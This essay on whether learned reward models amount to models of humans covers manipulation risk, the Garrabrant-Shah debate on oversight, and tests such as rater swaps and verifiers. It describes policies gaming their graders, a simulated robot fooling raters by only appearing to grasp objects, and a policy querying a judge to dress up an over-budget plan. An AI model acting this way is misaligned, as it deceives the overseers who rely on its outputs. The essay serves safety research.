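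Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with accurate models of people is very close, in the space of possible designs, to one that uses those models to manipulate people. One reader of the essay found this implausible and gave the example of a police data scientist who fits a simple formula to predict which crimes will be solved, so that detectives can concentrate on those. It would be strange to forbid this because the formula is too similar to a system that plans the perfect crime.

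A judge that only filters plans is much like this formula, since it makes predictions and does nothing with them. But a burglar who got hold of the formula could use its predictions to plan, by entering the details of many possible burglaries and choosing one that detectives probably wouldn't solve.

Approval scores are enough for a policy to find the best way of presenting a bad plan, provided it has information from another source that the plan is bad. Suppose a policy has information that its plan will go over budget, and it can query the transit judge as often as it needs to. If the report involves ten yes-or-no choices about presentation, such as whether to put the costs in an appendix, there are 1,024 possible versions. The policy can have the judge score them all and submit the one with the highest score, without any information about why planners like that version.

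They are much less useful for manipulation that takes several steps. To talk a planner into revealing a password, the policy would need to predict how the planner would answer its first message, what would make them suspicious and whom they might ask for advice. The transit judge was fitted to finished plans, so it has no information about any of this. A judge fitted to whole conversations could score a transcript in which the planner gives in, but something else would have to write the planner's replies. A pretrained language model can write them, so the base model is probably more dangerous than the ratings for this kind of manipulation.

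Garrabrant has argued that predicting people on a wide range of inputs is very similar to manipulating them. If so, the danger depends on how broad the ratings are. A judge of transit plans predicts one narrow kind of human reaction, while a judge for a chat assistant predicts reactions to advice, flattery, arguments and apologies.

In ordinary training, the policy can't query the judge before it acts. But a system that generates 64 candidates and keeps the one the judge scores highest compares actions by their predicted approval. This is a very simple kind of planning, limited to the candidates the policy generated.

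After the team deletes the judge, the policy keeps what it learned from the judge's scores. That may be only a set of habits, but the growing grader gap during o3's training suggests that a policy can also come to act on predictions about its grader. Deleting the grader wouldn't remove that tendency.

### Threats, mind crime and unexpected agents

A threat works only on something that has goals and can change its behaviour to protect them. A judge that turns plans into scores has no goals. A policy might adopt its score as a goal, but an outsider would then threaten the score rather than anything people value. The risk in the 2019 essay arises only if the policy adopts people's values as its own. Shah thinks this risk is a poor reason to avoid human models, because a system that shares people's values and can be threatened is still better than one that doesn't share them.

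Mind crime would require the judge's computation to include something whose experiences matter morally. Goldberg's weighted sums of 11 test scores clearly didn't. A judge that worked out a rater's beliefs step by step, as the human simulator does, would be more likely to, but a judge probably doesn't need that much detail to predict a rating. If large language models raise this problem at all, they probably raise it before anyone trains them on ratings.

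The worry about unexpected agents is that the best way to predict people who pursue goals may be to search through possible reasoners, and the search could find one with goals of its own. A judge would bring this risk only if part of it chose outputs for their consequences. Predicting a person's quick verdict doesn't seem to require such a part, even if the person plans ahead. The policy is more likely to contain one because its training rewards results, but that is also true when the grader is a proof checker.

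### Telling one kind of thinking from another

Garrabrant later came to think that the 2019 essay had left out the strongest reason for avoiding human models, which concerns oversight. Bensinger (2021) records this view in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a transcript of their conversation. Garrabrant thought that, with perhaps 20 years of serious work, overseers might be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. But Garrabrant saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people was trying to manipulate them or to help them in the intended way.

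The transit example shows why this is hard. Suppose the policy predicts that planners will find a long table confusing. It could use that same prediction to replace the table with a clear chart or to hide a cost in the table. If the policy is not supposed to model its readers at all, however, any sign that it does is a warning.

Overseers therefore need only a boundary that excludes dangerous thinking but allows enough other thinking for the system to be useful, not one that separates all good thinking from all bad thinking. Garrabrant proposes excluding all thinking about people. Shah was more optimistic about oversight in general, but agreed that it gets harder when the intended task is close to manipulation.

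Keeping the judge in a separate network might preserve this boundary if the team trained the policy from scratch on maps and travel data. The judge could then contain any amount of information about people, while overseers watched the policy for signs of reasoning about them. The policy would still have to reason about passengers to some extent, but not about planners reading reports.

Most policies that train against learned judges instead start as language models, which already contain a lot of information about people. DeepSeek's policy started as a copy of the judge. These policies are already on the wrong side of the boundary before they begin training against the judge.

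Even a policy that starts with no knowledge of people can learn to mislead them. The simulated robot fooled its human raters by only appearing to grasp objects, but an overseer who searched it for thoughts about people would almost certainly have found none. A separate judge can therefore preserve Garrabrant's boundary in such a policy, but the boundary only guards against misleading behaviour that involves thinking about people. It does not reveal errors that training selected because the judge missed them.

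Shah also doubted that a very capable system would remain safe. If it had goals, it might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the people who control those resources, and it could perhaps do so quickly.

### What avoiding human models would cost

Shah's broadest objection to the 2019 essay is that avoiding human models makes systems less useful. A system could do an enormous number of things, and its developers want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so picking one transit plan from a million takes about 20 bits. A general preference for plans with few side effects supplies only a small number of bits, and a really helpful system needs far more.

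A system that has all this information and interprets it correctly understands people very well, so it has at least an implicit human model. Avoiding human models therefore limits how useful a system can be. Shah compared Siri, Apple's voice assistant, with Samantha, the artificial companion in the film *Her*.

Other developers may not accept that limit. Shah thought research on avoiding human models would matter mainly if countries coordinated very strongly, or if one group got so far ahead that it could choose not to build the most useful systems. Shah thought the second case particularly unlikely. In the conversation Bensinger transcribed, Garrabrant put only a small probability on saving the world with systems that don't model people, but thought it high enough to justify much more research than the idea was getting.

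Shah's objection applies more to some of the information in ratings than to the rest. From 5,000 comparisons, the transit judge might learn that passengers hate changing buses and that planners skip appendices. Both facts help it predict the ratings, but a useful transit system needs many facts about passengers and can do without the one about appendices. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the ratings alone don't show which facts are about what people want and which are about their mistakes, so the team can't collect the useful information from ratings without risking collecting the rest too.

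### Three answers about the judge

People who agree about all these risks could still disagree about whether the judge is a human model. One view is that it is, because it predicts approval. This is the plainest reading of *Thoughts on Human Models*, which uses an approval predictor as an example. This view also fits the sign-flip bug and the loss of independent audits, since both depend only on the judge's predictions.

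The drawback is that this definition also covers Goldberg's formulas and the rule about page length. In the discussion of the 2019 essay, one reader suggested that almost every practical concept contains an implicit model of humans, with quantum field theory as a possible exception. Another replied that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, so a definition that excludes only fundamental physics must be the wrong one.

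Someone who cares mainly about manipulation could argue that the judge doesn't count as a human model, because it doesn't represent anyone or plan anything. The police formula supports this view, as does the lack of published evidence that ordinary judges contain separable representations of their raters. But under this definition, a team could truthfully say it had avoided human models even though it had given up much of the independence of its audits.

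One could also count the judge as a model of humans only when it is in a loop with an optimiser, a process that searches for outputs with high scores. This explains why a network that would do little harm as a filter could lead to such bad text when OpenAI used it as a reward. However, Wen and colleagues' policy learned to write misleading programs when its reward came from two unit tests, and unit tests don't become a model of a person when a policy is trained on them. The danger in a loop seems to come from the gap between what earns reward and what is good, whether or not a model of people created that gap.

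## How could one measure and reduce what a judge passes on about people?

Mutual information looks like the natural measure of how much a judge contains about people. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, pointed out in 2021 that the usual definition breaks down here. It would be

I(people; judge) = H(people) − H(people | judge),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose planners are equally likely to read appendices or to skip them, and anyone who examines the judge can tell which. Examining it reduces the uncertainty from one bit to zero, so the mutual information is one bit. But this assumes a range of possible worlds with different planners in them. There is only one world, and if we treat its people as fixed, H(people) is zero and so is the mutual information, however much the judge contains. To give the formula something to measure, a team would have to repeat the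 whole training process in worlds where humans are different.

The team could instead train a second system, a tester, to extract facts about people from the judge's internal activity. But the tester may already have learned those facts elsewhere. A language model can predict, without any data from the judge, that busy planners skip appendices. Christiano considered giving the tester too little time or computing power to learn such facts itself, but a model that has the facts could then easily hide them from the tester.

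Narrower questions are easier to answer than questions about humans in general, because humanity as a whole has no comparison group. A team can compare judges trained on ratings from different groups of people, or compare a judge with its own base model.

### Swap the raters

This test extends the origin test to policies, using two groups of planners whose weaknesses the team already knows. Say group A never reads appendices, while group B reads everything but is easily misled by maps. The team fits a judge to each group's ratings of the same plans, using the same base model and settings, and trains a policy against each judge. If the judges differ in the expected places, they learned the groups' mistakes from the ratings. If group A's policy then hides costs in appendices and group B's hides them in maps, the judges passed those mistakes on.

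Knowing the raters' weaknesses in advance makes small effects easier to find. In the earlier example, raters who ran two tests approved 30 buggy programs out of 1,000. If another group ran two different tests and approved 30 other buggy programs, judges fitted perfectly to each group's ratings would disagree on only 60 of the 1,000. Two judges fitted to the same ratings could disagree that much because of random choices in training. But on new programs with those kinds of bugs, the two groups' judges should disagree nearly every time.

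Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran part of this test with real groups in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained seven language models on different groups' ratings. Women rated the answers as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text. Conservative and Black participants gave higher marks for emotional awareness than liberal and white participants did, and models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings showed less emotional awareness. In each case, the stricter group's ratings produced the better-scoring models, by three to five percentage points.

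So information about a group of raters can reach a policy. The experiment can't be used to locate that information in a judge, because Ali and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate judge. Their groups also differed in opinion, not in known mistakes. Each person rated only five of the 1,761 answers, so the groups probably rated somewhat different answers.

Nobody seems to have run the full test, with judges, policies and known mistakes. Simulated raters would be an easy way to start. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes three: one gives stable and accurate ratings, one consistently rates a deceptive trap as moderately appealing, and one rates the trap erratically. Telling a language model to rate as a member of some group is even easier, but it is a poor substitute for real people. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026),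 only 5 of 11 such profiles moved judges in the same direction that the real group differed from the average.

Even if swapping the raters changes nothing, the judge may still contain a lot about people, because the swap can't reveal mistakes that both groups make. The base model can also hide the raters' effect or produce a similar one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor answers written by their own base model, whichever preference data they were trained on. A team that changed both the base model and the raters couldn't tell which had caused a difference in the judge.

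### Reuse the judge

The reuse test checks whether a judge helps predict human responses that it was never trained to predict, such as how long planners look at each page. The team fits the same simple predictor to the judge's internal activity and to its base model's. If the judge's activity gives better predictions, then training the judge on ratings added information about people, or at least made existing information easier to extract.

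This comparison seems to have been proposed for judges but not yet run. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) comes closest. It tests reward models' internal representations on six dimensions of preference and finds that they often do poorly at capturing several at once. But it tests for preferences between answers, which reward models learn to predict anyway.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) makes a similar comparison for policies, using 120 pairs of a base model and a version tuned for users. The researchers gave the models records of bargaining, persuasion and other multi-round games, and compared the predicted probability of each move with what the human player did. Across 10,050 decisions, the base model predicted people better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. Shapira and colleagues suggest that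 tuning makes models predict the behaviour people approve of, while real players bluff and retaliate.

The result reversed for choices between lotteries and for single-round games, where tuned models won about four times as often as they lost. In those games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. People's choices correlated with that equilibrium at .62. A judge could pass the reuse test in the same way, by getting better at finding the sensible answer in cases where people also find it.

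There is also a mathematical reason why preference training can make a policy imitate people less well. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, start with a model that gives each answer exactly as often as people do, and apply the same formula for ideal training as in the sign-flip example. Suppose people write a thorough answer 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time, the thorough answer's reward is two points higher, and β is 1. The trained policy will write the thorough answer 65% of the time. It would still match people only if every answer had the same reward.

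In experiments where people had written all the answers and voted on them, Yuan and colleagues gave popular answers more weight in training. The stronger the weighting, the less probability the models gave to unseen human answers. This also happened when they favoured unpopular answers or shuffled the weights at random. However, the experiments measured what the models would write, and a model may contain information about people that doesn't affect its writing.

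Some researchers have proposed using the reuse test in training. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a contest in 2022 for ways to make an AI system report what it knows, where the main danger was a human simulator. One strategy was to train a reporter that isn't useful for working out what a human will believe. A simulator has to reason much as a person does, so it should be easy to turn into a predictor of people. The Center lists three ways to check:

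- train another model to predict human behaviour from the reporter's internal activity;
- measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts human behaviour well;
- look for structural similarities between the reporter and an accurate predictor of people.

All of these require some human behaviour that differs from giving the right answer. The Center suggests using people's answers when they are unsure, or their estimates of their own uncertainty.

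The counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. For any reporter there is a more complicated version that gives the same answers but is very hard to adapt to other tasks. Cryptographers consider it plausible that a program can be scrambled so well that all anyone can do with it is run it, and much weaker scrambling would defeat these three checks. If simulating a person is much easier than reporting the truth, a scrambled simulator is still easier, so training might produce one. Unscrambling it could be harder than learning to predict people from scratch.

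This objection is good against training a system to pass the reuse test, but weaker against using the test as a measurement, because ordinary training doesn't reward a judge for scrambling information. The team should therefore keep the test out of training, and should still not treat a negative result as proof that the judge contains nothing about people.

### Check whether errors transfer

For this test, the team collects bad plans that the judge scored highly, mixes them with equally bad plans that it scored low, and shows them all to planners whose ratings the judge was not trained on. If these planners also prefer the plans the judge scored highly, they share some of its weaknesses and would make poor auditors of a policy trained on the judge's scores.

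Researchers have run versions of this test on judges. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, each pair exaggerated one feature, and judges disagreed with the majority of three people 39.4% of the time across all pairs. Language models prompted to act as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The judges may have learned a slight preference from the ratings and exaggerated it. When only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the exaggerated features had an average correlation of .36 with a reward model's choices and −.12 with people's. A judge's error can therefore originate in human ratings even if new people don't make the same error.

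Judges also make errors that almost no person would make. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted answers that were only punctuation, such as a single colon, up to 35% of the time.

When errors do transfer, the judge and the people may be responding to the same evidence. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which people saw two almost identical versions of a photograph, altered to influence image classifiers in different ways. They had unlimited time to decide which looked more like a cat, for example. Their choices leaned the same way as the classifiers', by about three to seven percentage points. The paper attributes this mostly to statistical patterns in natural images that affect both people and classifiers. That explanation doesn't require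 the classifiers to have a model of people.

The choice of materials can also exaggerate agreement. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed a study in which almost 90% of participants agreed with a classifier more often than chance about strange artificial images. On average, participants agreed with the classifier on only about 10% of the images, while guessing among the 48 labels would have produced 2% agreement. In a new experiment with four labels per image, people chose the classifier's label 49.8% of the time when the other labels were random. When all four labels suited some obvious feature of the image, such as its colour, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The transit team should likewise compare equally polished plans, because otherwise it may measure only the planners' preference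 for polish.

### Train the same policy on a verifier

The transit team could also train two copies of its policy on the same tasks, one against the judge and one against a computational verifier. New people would then check the wrong outputs of both. If they accept more of the wrong outputs from the copy trained against the judge, the difference comes from the reward and not from reinforcement learning in general.

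Wen and colleagues' control with a correctness reward is the main example with human evaluators. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, ran the training half of the comparison with a learned judge. On problems whose answers are hard to check, the same starting model scored 54.6 after training against a mathematical reward model and 57.1 after training against a rule-based checker. These scores measure accuracy, so we can't use them to determine which policy's errors would mislead people. The reward model is also a poor stand-in for a judge of human approval, because developers mostly train that type on checkable answers.

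A verifier's own mistakes can distort the comparison. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 answers that automatic checkers had rejected were correct, and most of these differed from the expected answer only in language, formatting or notation. Unit tests more often err by accepting wrong programs. The two copies may also fail on different questions, so the team should compare their errors on questions that both get wrong. Even a clear difference between the copies wouldn't show whether the judge's influence came from its raters or its base model, which the rater swap is meant to test.

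### Give the judge less to pass on

Developers can reduce what raters reveal about themselves by asking narrower questions. A planner asked "Does every district have a route?" has less room to apply personal taste than one asked "Is this a good plan?" Ratings of overall approval reward whatever people like. In *PRISM-X* (2026), models fine-tuned on people's preferences gave opening answers that were 71 characters longer on average, and length predicted higher ratings. Factual labels still contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the human step labels in PRM800K are wrong.

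Simpler labels can also make training less effective. A rating on a five-point scale carries at most 2.3 bits, and a yes-or-no rating at most one. Ali and colleagues found that training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. Keeping every rating also worked better than taking a majority vote, which reduced toxicity by only 0.158. Some of the detail that reveals how raters differ is evidently useful for training.

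Another option is to rate results rather than the process behind them, which keeps out raters' ideas about what good reasoning looks like. Judges of process can be very sensitive to presentation. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of the reward a policy had gained from such a judge disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. But a judge of results will reward a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so this option gives up a useful check on the reasoning.

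Alternatively, the judge could start with less information about people. A small judge trained from random weights on four numbers per plan has almost none, but it can't read a report. A compromise that works for some subjects is to filter the pretraining text. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removes documents related to biological threats. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered instead, the equivalent was about a thirtieth. Filtering worked better on larger models and didn't noticeably lower scores on other subjects. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that filtering out text on biological threats can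 remain effective even when someone deliberately retrains the model on the subject.

Knowledge of people would be much harder to remove than knowledge of medicine. A text about bridges may contain no medicine, but it still contains evidence of how its author reasons and what the author expects readers to notice. Nobody seems to have tried filtering out knowledge of people, and a judge that could no longer tell what planners like would be useless as a substitute for them. However, Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, so perhaps a judge could learn to penalise flattery without containing much about why it works.

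The team could also let the policy query the judge less often, which in principle limits what the policy can learn. But harm can come early. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, reward and true performance diverged after about 250 training steps with one logic checker and about 450 with a learned judge. With another judge, policies that collapsed had mostly settled on empty answers within about 170 steps. Yue and Vance's policy needed only 12 verdicts to learn to refuse a whole kind of question.

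How much the policy gains from a judge's mistake, and how often it encounters that mistake, may matter more than the number of queries. In one experiment in the review, a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit a similar loophole that worked only half the time.

### Use verifiers where they exist

A verifier is the most direct remedy because it can avoid rewarding errors that people would miss. Tao and colleagues compared several graders on 750 answers to problems that are hard to check automatically.

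| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, most lenient threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, strictest threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Their method combines the two types of grader. The checker sorts the answers into accepted and rejected, and the reward model then ranks the answers within each group. For example, rejected answers might receive between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1, so the reward model can't score a rejected answer above an accepted one. On the problems where the reward model alone gave 54.6 and the checker alone gave 57.1, the combination gave 66.3.

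The judge can still do harm when the checker rejects every attempt at a problem, because the judge's scores alone then determine which attempts training reinforces. Keeping the scores in a narrow range doesn't weaken this effect, since the usual training procedure divides rewards by their spread. Some of the rejected attempts are right answers in an unusual format, which helps explain why the combination works so well. The rest are wrong, and the judge may give the highest scores to the most convincing of them. A cautious team could use the judge only to rank accepted answers, but would probably lose some of the improvement.

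Verifiers also leave some checks to people. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Developers often return to human preferences later in training. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on verifiable rewards first, then used example answers and preferences in the final stages to improve its language.

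### Christiano's case against hiding information

Filtering keeps facts about people away from an AI system. In 2021 Christiano argued against relying on filtering to stop a system from predicting what humans would say instead of answering honestly.

One reason is that anything people make is evidence of how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. Even a map of existing stations reveals something about what earlier planners cared about. A system can use such evidence to predict its evaluators' answers, but it may not help the system answer honestly, so this leak of information about people could make training favor prediction. Christiano thought a moderate leak might be harmless but was uncomfortable depending on that. Language models can learn a lot from very little data. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that only occasionally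 contained a few French words.

Training a system on human answers also gives it information about how people think. To answer in human terms, the system has to connect its own picture of the world with people's concepts, and Christiano argued that the training answers already contain enough information to work out how people see the world. A judge trained on human ratings has the same problem, and filtering its pretraining text can't prevent it because the information comes with the labels.

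Entrants in the 2022 contest proposed a more elaborate way to hide information. They would compress a system's internal state so that it still supported answers to many questions but no longer showed what a human observer would see. The Alignment Research Center replied that the most efficient compression might involve simulating a person, keeping only the distinctions that person would make and copying their mistakes. It wasn't sure that such compression is computationally feasible. In practice, it expected the best compressor to translate the system's state faithfully in some places and imitate people in others.

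Christiano's general worry was "security through obscurity", which means protecting something by keeping the method secret. Here the protection would depend on hiding a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working them out. Christiano preferred methods that work even if the AI has a good model of people and of its own training. By that standard, verifiers look better than filtering, since a sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof even from a policy that can predict which lines a mathematician will skim. Christiano had some hope that including other AI systems in the training process would make it too complex for an AI to predict, and compared this to hiding a secret key instead of a whole design.

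Christiano conceded that a system with no information about humans couldn't reuse a model of them to answer questions, which would completely prevent one way the problem could arise. Hiding information also breaks the specific arguments Christiano had recently given for why honest answering is hard to train. If other approaches failed, Christiano was willing to return to those arguments and look for more loopholes that hiding information might open.
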